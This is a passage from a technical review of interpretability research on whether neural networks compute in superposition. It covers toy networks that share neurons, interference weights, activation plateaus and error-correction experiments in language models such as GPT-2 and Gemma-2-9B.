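The functions are simple because each depends on a single input and the neurons already apply the required ReLU. The network has to keep 100 such functions separate, but unlike a network solving the universal AND task, it never has to combine two inputs. The inputs also vary continuously, while the constructions of Hänni and colleagues use yes-or-no features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim see their codewords as an instance of the random sparse codes in those constructions, but call the match suggestive rather than exact. The network that Newgas trained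 to compute ANDs had dense connections.

The network also has only one layer, so no later layer depends on its outputs being accurate. It therefore doesn't need the correction layer used in the deeper constructions. Its success is weak evidence that training would also produce networks that compute in superposition over several steps.

The most obvious objection is that the loss is unusual. Language models train on cross-entropy, which measures how much probability the model gives to the correct next token. If only a specially chosen loss produced shared neurons, the result would have little relevance to language models.

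The result may be less special than that, because squared error does lead to sharing in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, which only store features. Shi and colleagues conclude that the task, the architecture and the loss need to be studied together. One important difference is probably that the toy models apply a ReLU to their final outputs. This removes small interference, so sharing can reduce the squared error. In the compressed computation task, the outputs are linear, so all the interference counts toward the error. Language models are closer to the toy models in this respect, because they have more nonlinear layers after most of their computation.

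Second, a different loss has produced similar codes. *Neural networks learn bloom filters* (2026) trained a network to identify which few tokens were present in its input, using a loss that compares probability distributions, much like cross-entropy. This network also learned to use a small set of neurons for each token. Its task is different because it ignores the tokens' strength, but the result shows that sparse codes don't require a fourth-power loss.

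The evidence from larger or more constrained versions of the compressed computation task is limited. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim restored the random 1,000-dimensional embedding without the residual connection and found that the codewords and errors barely changed. With an embedding of only 50 dimensions, so the inputs were also in superposition, the relative spread of errors rose from 0.03 to 0.20. The network still served all the functions, but less evenly. A network with 500 neurons, 1,000 functions and a 500-dimensional embedding had a spread of 0.06. For these last two networks, the researchers measured only the errors and did not check for codewords.

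## Codes, inhibition and biases in trained weights

The codewords of the fourth-power network are visible in its weights without running it. In other trained networks, the theory suggests looking for functions assigned to overlapping groups of neurons, negative weights that cancel interference, and negative biases that block it. But training also produces these patterns for other reasons, and some networks that share neurons lack them.

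### The absolute-value network

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 hidden ReLU neurons to output the absolute value of each of 100 inputs between −1 and 1. Computing one absolute value takes two neurons, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so 40 neurons are enough to compute 20 of them exactly. Each neuron was used for a single input when the inputs were dense, but many were used for several when the inputs were sparse enough.

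In one of the trained networks, some neurons had unequal weights for the inputs that shared them. For example, inputs a and b might share the neuron ReLU(2a − b/2), whose output goes to a's result with weight 1/2 and to b's result with weight 2.

- If a is 1 and b is 0, the neuron outputs 2. The result for a is 1, which is correct, but b's result receives 4 instead of 0.
- If b is −1 and a is 0, the neuron outputs 1/2. The result for b is 1, which is correct, and a's result receives only 1/4 instead of 0.

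A second neuron corrects the large error. It responds when a is positive and has a strong negative weight to b's result. If that weight is −5, b's result receives 4 − 5 = −1, which the final ReLU turns into 0. With equal weights, each input would leak 1 into the other's result, and both results would need correcting. The uneven weights move nearly all of the error to one result, where a single inhibiting neuron can remove it. But the network then gets b wrong when both inputs are active. For a = 1 and b = −1, b's result is 0 instead of 1. If the inputs are sparse, they are rarely active together.

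The distinguishing sign is a negative weight paired with a positive leak from the same input. Negative weights alone are common. For example, a language model may lower the scores of French words in a Chinese text simply because they are unlikely there. That inhibition would be useful even without a leak, whereas the inhibition in the absolute-value network would serve no purpose without one.

Elhage and colleagues worked this out for one network with little sharing, and left a few of its weights unexplained. The network also has 100 more ReLUs on its outputs, and the repair depends on them. This example therefore shows how inhibition can manage interference, but not that 40 neurons can compute 100 functions with linear readouts.

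### Negative biases

A negative bias acts as a threshold. With a bias of −0.2, a ReLU turns an interference reading of 0.15 into 0 and reduces an active feature's reading from 1 to 0.8. A network that computes in superposition could use such thresholds, but so could a network that only stores features.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows this in autoencoders that compress and restore the words in a text. When "Christmas" appeared alone, one autoencoder restored it with a value of 0.2 instead of the correct 1. In 81 percent of the samples containing the word, interference from the other words brought the value closer to 1. When related words appeared without "Christmas", a negative bias and a ReLU kept the output from wrongly turning on, so the network needs a threshold even though it computes no new function of the words.

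A neuron dedicated to a single AND also has a negative bias, as in ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1). The fourth-power network has no biases, but its small negative weights outside each codeword have the same effect. Positive biases may be more informative in some cases. Elhage and colleagues found that a network that only had to copy its inputs through a ReLU layer had positive biases throughout, which kept its neurons in their linear range.

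### Shared codes in networks trained on AND formulas

In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) looked for codes in the signs of trained weights. Their main example is a network with 16 yes-or-no inputs, 16 hidden neurons and one output. The inputs form eight pairs, and the output should be 1 if both members of at least one pair are active.

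In each neuron with a positive output weight, the two inputs of a pair have nearly identical first-layer weights. The weights look disordered until paired inputs are placed side by side and the other neurons are left out. For example, the paired inputs 3 and 11 both have positive weights to neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15. Neuron 4 also serves three other pairs. Input 4 belongs to a different pair and shares only neurons 0 and 4 with input 3, so inputs 3 and 11 together produce a much stronger signal than inputs 3 and 4.

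Neurons with negative output weights reduce the remaining error. Inputs 3 and 4 both excite neuron 3, which lowers the output and offsets the false signal from neurons 0 and 4. Inputs 3 and 11 have opposite signs in neuron 3, so they largely cancel and the correct signal remains.

The first-layer weights were enough to recover the whole formula. The method took the absolute values of each input's weights and matched that input with the other input whose values correlated most closely with its own. In tests on ten random formulas for each combination of network size and amount of training data, it was almost always right when the network had learned the formula well.

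Adler and colleagues also report that such sign patterns occur far more often than in random weights and develop gradually during training. This is good evidence that training builds shared codes, but shared codes do not show that a network computes more functions than it has neurons. This network had 16 neurons, and eight ANDs need only eight. Adler and colleagues suggest that training settles on overlapping codes because they far outnumber non-overlapping ones.

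A second set of experiments limited the number of hidden neurons. The networks had 32 inputs and 16, 32 or 64 hidden neurons, and the formulas had between 2 and 64 clauses, each an AND of four inputs. Errors began when the number of clauses reached the number of neurons, as they would if each clause had its own neuron.

Half the training samples satisfied a clause, so a network with 16 neurons that computed 16 of 64 clauses and ignored the rest would get about 37 percent of the samples wrong. The training error stayed below 14 percent at every size, so the neurons probably served more than one clause each. However, the network has only one output, which doesn't need to indicate which clause is satisfied, so using statistics that are merely correlated with many clauses could also lower its error.

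Biases and inhibition also depended on the task in these experiments. With few clauses, nearly all neurons with positive output weights had negative biases. From about 15 to 20 clauses on, more and more of them had positive biases, regardless of network width. The networks with 32 and 64 neurons were still accurate at that point, so Adler and colleagues conclude that negative biases are helpful but not crucial. About half the neurons had negative output weights, but very few did in other experiments where 90 percent of the training examples were positive. The amount of inhibition therefore depended partly on the balance of the training data.

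### Dense weights for all pairs

The dense network that Newgas trained on every pairwise AND has no small codewords. About three quarters of its weights are near 0.1 and the rest near −0.25. For any two inputs, the neurons fall into four groups according to their weights on those inputs. The table shows one neuron's output in each group, with a bias of 0.05 and no other active inputs.

| Weights for the two inputs | Neither active | First active | Second active | Both active |
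|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 and −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.25 and 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| −0.25 and −0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readout computes the AND by adding the first and last rows, subtracting the two middle rows and multiplying the result by 4. This gives 1 if both inputs are active and 0 otherwise. When other inputs are active, each output is noisy, and the readout averages over the many neurons in each group.

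The first row only counts active inputs, which a weighted sum could also do. The nonlinear part comes entirely from neurons with at least one negative weight, because the ReLU cuts off their outputs. A negative weight in this circuit therefore doesn't mean the input counts against the AND.

The same neurons also provide functions that the network was not trained to compute. Multiplying each middle row by 20/3 and subtracting 40/3 times the last row gives the exclusive or of the two inputs. One cannot tell from the first-layer weights alone which of these functions a later layer uses.

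According to Newgas, training favors this dense arrangement over the sparse design of Hänni and colleagues partly because it averages the noise over all neurons. He estimates that the variance of a readout is proportional to s²/d for s active inputs and d neurons, compared with s/(pd) in the sparse design, where p is the share of neurons connected to each input. If s is small and the layer is wide, the dense circuit has less noise.

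The other reason is weight decay, a common training penalty on the sum of the squared weights. A single weight of 1 has a penalty of 1. Ten weights of 0.1 on equally active neurons deliver the same total signal with a penalty of only 0.1. Spreading a function over many neurons therefore reduces the penalty, even if there are enough neurons for each function to have its own.

The contrast with the theory is also limited, because the sparse design only becomes sparse in layers much wider than 1,000 neurons. Its proof sets the share p to (log m)²/√d for m inputs and d neurons, which is about 0.67 for 100 inputs and 1,000 neurons. In any case, the dense network computes the ANDs with shared neurons, so the lack of a sparse code in a trained network does not refute computation in superposition.

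The two-valued weights show that training changed the layer, but the change may not matter much. When Newgas froze the first layer at random values and trained only the readouts, the loss was higher by just a constant factor. With ten or more active inputs, especially in narrow layers, training sometimes left the first-layer weights at their initial values and changed only the readouts. Newgas therefore offers another interpretation, that if a layer stores sparse features in sufficiently random directions, any logical function of a few of them can be read out with some error. He also doubts that such clean two-valued weights would appear outside toy models.

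### A code that predicts its own failures

The network in Alex Gibson's *neural networks learn bloom filters* does have sparse codes. Its input combines the vectors of a few tokens, each with a random positive strength. The network must assign equal probability to these tokens and none to the others, although the vocabulary is much larger than the number of dimensions.

A Bloom filter is a data structure for checking whether an item belongs to a set. It gives every item a few random positions and marks the positions of all the members. It accepts any item whose positions are all marked, so it never rejects a member but occasionally accepts a non-member. For example, if the members have positions {1, 4, 7} and {2, 4, 9}, it will accept a non-member with positions {1, 2, 9}.

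Gibson built such a filter by hand from ReLU neurons. Each neuron reads the value at one position and outputs the amount above a ceiling set by its negative bias. A negative output weight then subtracts this excess from the value. With a ceiling of 1, the values 1.2, 2 and 3.1 all become 1. The negative bias and the inhibition serve to equalize the strengths of the marked positions, not to suppress noise at unmarked ones.

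The trained network looks much like this design. Its input weights form two groups, and its large positive input weights have exactly the same pattern as its negative output weights. The codes also predict its mistakes. In a batch of sampled token sets, no outsider received a high probability unless the members' codes completely covered its own. Outsiders with one uncovered position received smaller probabilities of similar size.

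This is stronger evidence than the shape of the weights alone, because the predictions could have failed. They also reverse the usual view of interference. Errors on a given input are less likely if the members' codes overlap, because overlapping codes cover fewer positions in total.

But the explanation is incomplete. Gibson could not show why the members' probabilities are so nearly equal. The final conversion of scores into probabilities also helps separate members from outsiders. With five positions per token, an outsider with four positions covered would score 80 percent as high as a member, and only the conversion would make its probability much smaller. Gibson says there is no evidence that large language models use Bloom filters.

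### Recognizing names with two neurons

A network with more facts than neurons may use a method that involves no sharing. In one experiment, a network received a first name and a last name and had to answer whether together they named one of eight famous athletes. The correct answer was yes for "Babe Ruth" and no for "Peyton Ruth".

The experimenters first designed a solution with six shared neurons. Each neuron responds to the first and last names of four athletes and has a bias of −1, so it fires only if it receives both a first and a last name on its list. Each athlete activates three of the six neurons, and the network outputs yes if at least three fire. "Peyton Manning" activates three neurons, "Peyton Ruth" two and "Babe Jordan" none. The number of neurons needed grows with the logarithm of the number of athletes, so 12 neurons are enough for 64.

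They then trained a six-neuron network on the same task. A couple of its neurons worked roughly as in the design, but others formed pairs that used a different method. Each first name has a score, and the matching last name has the opposite score:

- Babe +1, Ruth −1
- Peyton +2, Manning −2
- Michael +3, Jordan −3

The scores of a first and last name add up to 0 if and only if the two belong to the same athlete. "Peyton Ruth", for example, gives 2 − 1 = 1. One neuron detects positive sums and the other negative sums, and both push the output toward "no". Two neurons can handle any number of names this way, provided that no two athletes share a first or last name.

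This is a small example of the dense explanation. The two neurons respond to every name, but they compute only the size of a single sum. A later layer cannot determine from their outputs which athlete the name belongs to, but it can from the outputs of the shared neurons. Checking whether the neurons' outputs identify each fact is therefore a better test than counting memorized facts per neuron, which would not distinguish the two methods.

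The neurons with negative output weights in the formulas of Adler and colleagues use a similar method. Paired inputs tend to have opposite weights in these neurons, so the neurons respond when one member of a pair appears without the other. Because the recovery method ignores signs, it would also work on a network made only of such neurons, as long as they used several different sets of scores. Recovering the formula therefore doesn't prove that the network uses shared codes.

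### Interference weights

In most of these networks, each input has its own entry, so a researcher can read the weights directly. In a language model, features pass from layer to layer through a space with fewer dimensions than features. A researcher finds how strongly feature A affects feature B by multiplying the direction A writes by the direction B reads. The result is called a virtual weight.

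*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) studies how superposition affects virtual weights, the connections between features. Its simplest network compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstructs them. Ideally, each feature would affect only itself. But the network has only 2,000 weights to produce 10,000 virtual weights, so nearly all features affect one another slightly. These unwanted connections are called interference weights.

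If a researcher knows the ideal weights, they can subtract them from the actual ones, and the remainder is interference. Otherwise, they can remove one virtual weight at a time and measure the loss. Removing a real weight increases the loss, while removing an interference weight leaves it unchanged or reduces it.

The size of a weight does not reliably show whether it is real or interference. In a second toy network, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and a more complicated target, the two kinds of weight overlapped in size. Comparing two networks trained from different starting points may help. In the simplest network, the real weights were clearly positive both times, while the interference weights were unrelated between the two. This held best when training stopped early, because with full training the interference weights became more structured too. Olah and colleagues call the work very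 preliminary and ask readers to have low confidence in its claims.

*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) tested a method for ranking the virtual weights in a toy network of this kind. Keeping only the highest-ranked weights gave a lower loss than using the complete network, so the interference weights raised the loss overall.

Interference complicates the search for inhibition. If the direction that A writes points partly away from the direction that B reads, A will lower B even if this serves no purpose. A negative virtual weight may therefore correct for interference or be interference itself.

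### What the weights of a small language model show

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference weights in a transformer trained on English text and code. The model has one layer, 1,024 neurons and 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its neurons with 4,096 features from a transcoder, a network trained to reproduce a layer's output using features that are easier to interpret. This produced about 331 million virtual weights.

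One of these weights is the strongest direct connection from the word fragment "IN", as in "ACETYLCHOLINE", and it favors "utions" as the next fragment. But "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight can only make the prediction worse. Its effect is small because other parts of the model lower the score of "utions".

This resembles the leak and repair in the absolute-value network, but other parts of the model may disfavor "utions" only because it is an unlikely continuation of upper-case text. One could test this by removing the connection from "IN" and checking whether the opposing weights still improve the predictions. Turner and colleagues don't report such a test.

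They did find inhibition with an ordinary function in one feature, which is active mainly on line breaks in code. The feature's weight from the line-break token is only weakly positive, and its strongest negative weights come from other whitespace tokens. Both kinds of token receive similar activating signals through attention, which brings in information from earlier text. The negative weights raise the threshold for the other whitespace tokens, so the feature responds mainly to line breaks. Loss measurements confirmed that these weights are helpful.

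Turner and colleagues found both helpful and harmful weights of every size throughout the model. Ranking weights by their effect on the model's predictions worked better than ranking them by size. Removing the 70 percent with the least effect raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats (the usual unit for a language model's loss), from about 3.3 at the end of training. But in a random sample, 47.6 percent of the weights were helpful on average. Even in this tiny model, tens of millions of weights would have a statistically clear benefit and still need interpreting.

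None of this shows that the model computes in superposition. Interference weights would also appear in a model with a separate neuron for every function if its features passed through a space with too few dimensions. "IN" and "utions" are even connected by a path that bypasses the neurons.

There is less evidence from larger models. Turner and colleagues report that many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku had no effect over millions of tokens because the features they connect were never active together. The researchers suspected interference but did not test for it. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) interprets features of Gemma-2-9B from the weights, then removes features to check the predicted effects. This check helps avoid treating spurious weights as meaningful, but it tests what individual features do rather than how many functions share a neuron.

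## Error correction in language models under perturbation

Researchers can seldom tell from a language model's weights which functions its neurons serve, but they can perturb (slightly change) its activations and measure how the later layers respond. According to Hänni and colleagues, a network that computes in superposition over many layers has to suppress small errors while letting active features through. Small changes in most directions should therefore have little effect on the later layers, while changes along a feature should start to have an effect at a smaller size.

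### Activation plateaus

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) rotated this vector in random directions near the start of GPT-2 small, without changing its length. The model's predictions barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees, a flat stretch called an activation plateau. When they started from a random vector with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the predictions changed immediately.

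Error correction could explain the plateau. A random change adds a little to thousands of inactive features, and each addition may be too small for the network to react. A change aimed at one or a few features should cross a threshold sooner. Heimersheim and Mendel found that changes toward another real activation ended the plateau earlier than random changes. But *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) introduced a better random baseline, and Heimersheim and Mendel's post now includes a note that baseline effects may explain much of the difference.

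Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved an activation step by step from one prompt's value to another's. For unrelated prompts, the output stayed close to the first prompt's output, jumped, and then stayed close to the second's. In untrained models the output changed almost evenly along the way, and the jump became sharper with more training, so models learn these plateaus. The jump was also sharper in larger models. They found similar results in several model families, but not in Gemma.

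MLP neurons seem to be responsible for the plateaus in GPT-2 Large. *Activation Plateaus* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) found that the plateaus became flatter with every layer between the perturbation and the measurement. Holding the MLP outputs constant removed them completely, while holding the attention outputs constant had little effect. This fits error correction by neurons, but any series of layers that each pull nearby activations slightly together would also produce such plateaus.

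In a comment on the 2024 post, Lawrence argued that plateaus can occur without superposition. A model that predicts text well must give similar answers to similar inputs, so it has to tolerate small variations around real activations. Heimersheim agreed that the experiments could not show whether a model uses superposition, but replied that the model still needs some mechanism to achieve this tolerance.

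### Comparing one direction with a mixture of two

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, designed a more specific test. An even mixture of two feature directions contains less of each feature than a pure direction does. If a model has a separate threshold for each feature, the mixture should have to go further before the model reacts. Their procedure has four steps:

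1. They take the residual stream at layer 2, at the last token of a five-token text.
2. They rotate it toward a chosen direction, keeping its length fixed, and measure how far this shifts the residual stream at the second-to-last layer.
3. They record the plateau-breaking angle, which is the smallest angle at which the median shift over 30 texts exceeds a threshold. The threshold is half the largest shift that the less responsive of the two pure directions can produce.
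4. They repeat this for a range of mixtures of the two directions and fit a curve to the angles.

The curve has one free number, the exponent p:

(sin α · cos φ / sin α₁)^p + (sin α · sin φ / sin α₂)^p = 1

Here α₁ and α₂ are the plateau-breaking angles of the two pure directions, and α is the angle for a mixture of the two. The mixing angle φ runs from 0 degrees (only the first direction) to 90 degrees (only the second).

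For an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions, the formula simplifies to sin α = 2^(1/2 − 1/p) × sin α₁. For example, α₁ is 30 degrees if the plateau ends at 30 degrees along each pure direction.

| Exponent p | Angle for an even mixture | Increase in sin α |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30.0° | None |
| 2.4 | 32.0° | 6 percent |
| 3 | 34.1° | 12 percent |
| No upper limit | 45.0° | 41 percent |

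An exponent of 2 means that the model reacts to a mixture as readily as to the pure directions. At an exponent of 2.4, the difference is only two degrees, so the test depends on measuring small differences reliably.

### Why an exponent of 2 cannot favor enough directions

The curve comes from a simple model in which the response to a perturbation v depends only on a sum, q(v). For each direction that the network favors, the sum includes the absolute value of that direction's overlap with v, raised to the power p and multiplied by a weight.

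If p is 2, q is a quadratic form. For any two perpendicular directions u and v of length 1, the squares then give

q((u + v)/√2) + q((u − v)/√2) = q(u) + q(v)

If the model's response is quadratic and adding the two directions makes it less sensitive, subtracting them must make it more sensitive by the same amount. The model therefore can't be more sensitive to both pure directions than to all their mixtures.

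Having more features than dimensions makes this worse. For example, if three favored directions in a plane are 60 degrees apart and have equal weights, a perturbation gives the same total in every direction. Along one of the favored directions the total is 1 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1.5, and halfway between two of them it is 3/4 + 3/4 + 0 = 1.5. In general, d perpendicular axes and one sensitivity for each axis fully describe a quadratic form in d dimensions, so it cannot single out any further directions.

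A larger exponent shrinks small overlaps more than large ones. Three directions in a plane are too crowded for a modest increase to help, but directions in a large space can be farther apart. For 16,384 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, all with weight 1, the table shows the approximate average of q for an unrelated direction and for one of the 16,384.

| Exponent p | Unrelated direction | Favored direction |
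|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 2.4 | 0.89 | 1.89 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 1.10 |

At p = 2, the combined contributions of the other features largely obscure that of the relevant one. At p = 2.4, the favored direction clearly stands out, but with a million features the same calculation gives about 54.5 for an unrelated direction and 55.5 for a favored one. An exponent of 2.4 could therefore favor tens of thousands of features in this space, but not a million.

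### Results for features and controls

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested three kinds of candidate feature in Gemma-2-9B. The first kind, a contrastive direction, is the average difference between activations on matched texts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They built 33, of which 14 were for concepts such as gender and wealth, 10 for natural languages and 9 for programming languages. The second kind, MELBO directions, comes from an optimizer that searches for directions with a large effect on later layers. The third consists of the 33 most active directions in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary.

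The controls were random directions, the directions along which activations vary most (PCA directions), and averages of 30 differences between unrelated texts. The last control is the most demanding because it is built the same way as contrastive directions, but without a shared concept.

| Directions | Mean p | 95% interval | Median p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 | 2.30 |
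| Autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 | 2.19 |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 | 2.16 |
| Differences between unrelated texts | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 | 2.02 |
| PCA | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 | 1.97 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 | 2.02 |

The contrastive and autoencoder directions are clearly separate from the controls. The MELBO result is weaker because its interval starts just above 2 and overlaps all three control intervals.

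The contrastive result also held in five models from other families: Yi-1.5-9B, Mistral-7B-v0.3, Qwen3-1.7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The mean exponent stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 across these models and many changes to the procedure, including other layers, thresholds, text sources and measures of the response. Gemma's clear result is slightly surprising because Janiak and colleagues had found it to be an exception, though they used a different procedure.

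In another check, the researchers gradually rotated 40 pairs of contrastive directions toward random ones. The median exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0. The effect therefore depends on the particular directions and is not a general property of the layer.

The autoencoder result is in tension with an earlier report on the same project. In March 2026, *Finding features in Transformers* found that autoencoder directions broke the plateau about as late as random ones, and counted this as evidence that autoencoders don't find the features a model uses. Both results can be true, because the earlier experiments measured how soon a direction triggers a response, while the exponent compares each direction only with its own mixtures. The choice of features also differed, since the March experiments mainly used the autoencoder features most active on the particular text. Still, two tests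 based on the same idea of error correction give conflicting evidence about whether these directions are special.

### Controls that are still missing

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim do not report an exponent for an untrained model. Janiak and colleagues showed that the plateaus appear only with training, and an untrained model that responds almost linearly would probably give an exponent near 2. But contrastive directions also reflect differences between the input texts, which exist before training. Measuring the exponent in a randomly initialized copy of one of the six models would show how much of the effect comes from training.

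The experiments also only add the two directions, never subtract them. A quadratic response can imitate a higher exponent for the sum or the difference, but not both. If two directions have equally large effects on the later layer and these effects partly cancel, with a cosine similarity of −0.11, an even mixture must go about 6 percent further, just as at p = 2.4. The resulting curve differs from the fitted one by at most about 1 percent, which is about the same as the fitting error in the paper's main example.

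Such cancellation would have to occur consistently to explain the average over 318 contrastive pairs. That seems unlikely for concepts like wealth and age, where the choice of positive end is arbitrary, but it is harder to rule out for the 19 language and programming directions, which all compare a language with English. Testing the subtracted mixtures would show which explanation is right, because a quadratic response would make the model more sensitive to them, while separate thresholds would make it less sensitive to both added and subtracted mixtures.

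### A denoising network with known features

To check the method, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim applied it to a small network whose features they knew, based on a design by Dmitry Vaintrob. The network receives 4,096, 8,192 or 16,384 inputs, of which two are active, plus random noise. Its task is to return the inputs without the noise, using 1,024 neurons. Each neuron reads a random subset of the inputs with weights of 1 or −1, and the outputs use the same weights. The researchers did not train these weights. They chose only how many were nonzero and the values of two overall scale factors.

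For the true feature directions, the exponent was between 3 and 3.4. In one network with 8,192 inputs, changes along two individual features broke the plateau at sizes of about 4.1 to 4.3, while changes along an even mixture broke it at 4.7 and changes along random directions at 5.9. The exponent again fell toward 2 as the directions rotated away from the true features. At a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the true features, it was between 2.3 and 2.6, similar to the values for contrastive directions in language models.

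The measured exponent of 2.4 could therefore be an underestimate, because contrastive directions probably match the model's features only roughly. But this argument assumes that language models respond like the toy network, which suppresses small inputs by design. Its neurons apply the cube of tanh, a smooth, S-shaped function, so an input of 0.1 becomes about 0.001. The researchers also place little weight on the exact values.

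### Correction without shared neurons

The toy network shows that the test can detect error correction among features that share neurons, but it doesn't show that only shared neurons produce a high exponent. A layer with a separate neuron for each feature can give pure directions the largest possible advantage. If each neuron outputs zero until its input exceeds 1, a change along one feature triggers a response at a size of 1. An even mixture of two features has to reach 1.41, because each neuron receives only 0.71 times the mixture's size.

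Networks that only store features in superposition, like the autoencoders that restored the words of a text, also use these thresholds. A language model could apply them separately to the limited set of features each layer uses, without computing more functions per layer than it has neurons. So a high exponent is compatible both with computation in superposition and with storage in superposition plus ordinary thresholds.

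The experiments also tested too few directions to show that the model favors more directions than it has dimensions. The model has thousands of dimensions, and the experiments tested only 33 contrastive and 33 autoencoder directions. The exponents suggest that the response isn't quadratic, which leaves the possibility open, since a quadratic response could not favor more directions than dimensions. Even if researchers found the thousands of favored directions needed, they would have counted features and not the functions that neurons compute from them.

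In a post introducing the paper, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim say that they cannot directly show computation in superposition. They argue that it requires feature-specific error correction, and say they have found evidence of such correction. This is a reasonable description of the result, though only networks that compute over several layers require this correction.

A low exponent would not have refuted the hypothesis either, because the tested directions might not have been features. Ferreira da Silva later ran into this problem when he tested Qwen3.6-27B using directions from the J-lens, an Anthropic method that assigns a direction to each token. The exponents suggested that the model's error correction does not favor these directions. Since the J-lens otherwise seems to work well, he and Heimersheim lowered their confidence in both the J-lens and the exponent test.

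The opposite mismatch also occurred in preliminary experiments, when the two researchers tried to find features by searching for the directions with the highest exponents. The directions they found did not otherwise behave like features. They conclude that an exponent above 2 seems necessary for a feature but not sufficient. Whatever raises the exponent is therefore probably broader than a mechanism that protects individual features.

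### Regions that attract activations

One such broader mechanism might pull activations back toward the region they normally occupy when the model processes real text. Those normal activations may lie near a curved surface, or manifold, that fills only a small part of activation space. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim mention this possibility themselves.

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, provide some evidence for error correction in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models. They compared real activations with synthetic ones that had the same mean and covariance. Groups of layers tended to lengthen the real vectors moderately but often shortened the synthetic ones. At the most informative layers, a score based on this difference ranked a real activation above a synthetic one 96.5 to 99.7 percent of the time, depending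 on the model. As synthetic activations passed through more layers, the model gradually treated them more like real ones.

The researchers also found that real activations lie in separate basins, regions where the layers compress differences between nearby points. Between basins, the layers push activations apart. In Llama, English, Chinese and Greek text each had its own basin. Moving an English activation to the center of the neighboring basin was somewhat better at making the model write Chinese than adding a vector of fixed, tuned strength. On text unlike that used for tuning, it produced 77.9 percent Chinese tokens, compared with 74.8 percent for the fixed-strength vector, and 6.6 percent non-Chinese tokens, compared with 8.2 percent.

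Basins could produce exponents above 2 without a separate threshold for every feature. A contrastive direction from English to Chinese leads toward a basin that real text occupies. A mixture of the Chinese and Haskell directions may lead to a region where real activations are rare, so the layers might pull the activation back for longer. Differences between unrelated texts don't point toward any particular basin, so the basin explanation also predicts an exponent near 2 for them. This control, the most demanding one, therefore doesn't distinguish basins from feature-specific correction.

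The wealth and gender example fits this explanation less well. Text about poor women is common, and adding both directions made Gemma write about a homeless woman, yet this pair had an exponent of 2.40. Researchers could compare pairs of concepts that often occur together with pairs that rarely do. If basins explain the effect, the exponent should be higher for the rare pairs.

Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, built artificial activations from autoencoder directions. If a sparse set of active features were enough to produce a plateau, these activations should have had plateaus like those of real activations. Their plateaus were less distinct, and the autoencoder's reconstruction error explained little of the difference. Either the autoencoder had found the wrong features, or plateaus also depend on which features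 occur together, as they would if activations lay in basins.

### Layers that reverse the previous layer

All these experiments change activations artificially. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, looked for correction during normal operation. They compared what each layer adds to the residual stream with what the next layer adds. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), the two vectors tended to point in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. On average, the vectors from layers further apart did not oppose each other in this way.

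Training produces this pattern. In OLMo 7B, it was absent after 5 percent of training, began to appear by 21 percent and then grew stronger. It depends directly on the earlier layer's output. Doubling that output made the next layer oppose it more strongly, and removing it often made the next layer partly replace it. Most of the opposition came from the MLPs, the same components that create plateaus in GPT-2 Large.

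Computation in superposition requires a layer to remove faint interference and leave strong signals alone. Patrawala and colleagues divided a layer's output into perpendicular directions according to how the next layer responds to changes. They examined the 50 largest components, which together made up at least 15 percent of the output's variance. For many of these, the next layer's response was about −1, meaning it canceled the change. For others it was about 0.5, meaning it strengthened the change. The apparent error correction therefore cancels some of the largest parts of the output, not just faint noise.

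The opposition also grew almost linearly as the researchers scaled the earlier output up to twice its normal size. A threshold would instead suppress weak signals and let stronger ones through. The correction began to weaken beyond that size, so there may be a limit, but one far above the level expected for interference.

Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer writes several candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit the context. For example, at the token "202" in "1,808,202", a layer might write features for hundred, thousand and million, and the next layer would remove the wrong ones. They did not test this explanation, but it fits their findings that corrections are more frequent for numbers, dates and line breaks, which depend heavily on context, and that the number of corrections per token rises by about one for every 1,000 tokens of earlier text. Removing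 the wrong candidates would be useful even if every feature had its own dimension and every function its own neuron.

The two phenomena also do not always occur in the same models. GPT-2 has clear activation plateaus but no systematic opposition between neighboring layers, and the same seems to hold for Microsoft's Phi models, so plateaus must have another cause, at least in these models. In families where layers do correct each other, the exponent is harder to interpret, because a later layer may cancel different parts of an earlier layer's output for a pure direction than for a mixture.

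## Factual recall: shared neurons or a lookup table

Perturbation experiments show how a model treats individual features, but not how many functions its neurons compute. Factual recall may offer a way to count those functions. To answer that Michael Jordan plays basketball, a model has to combine a first name and a surname that each occur in many other people's names, and it can do this for a great many such pairs.

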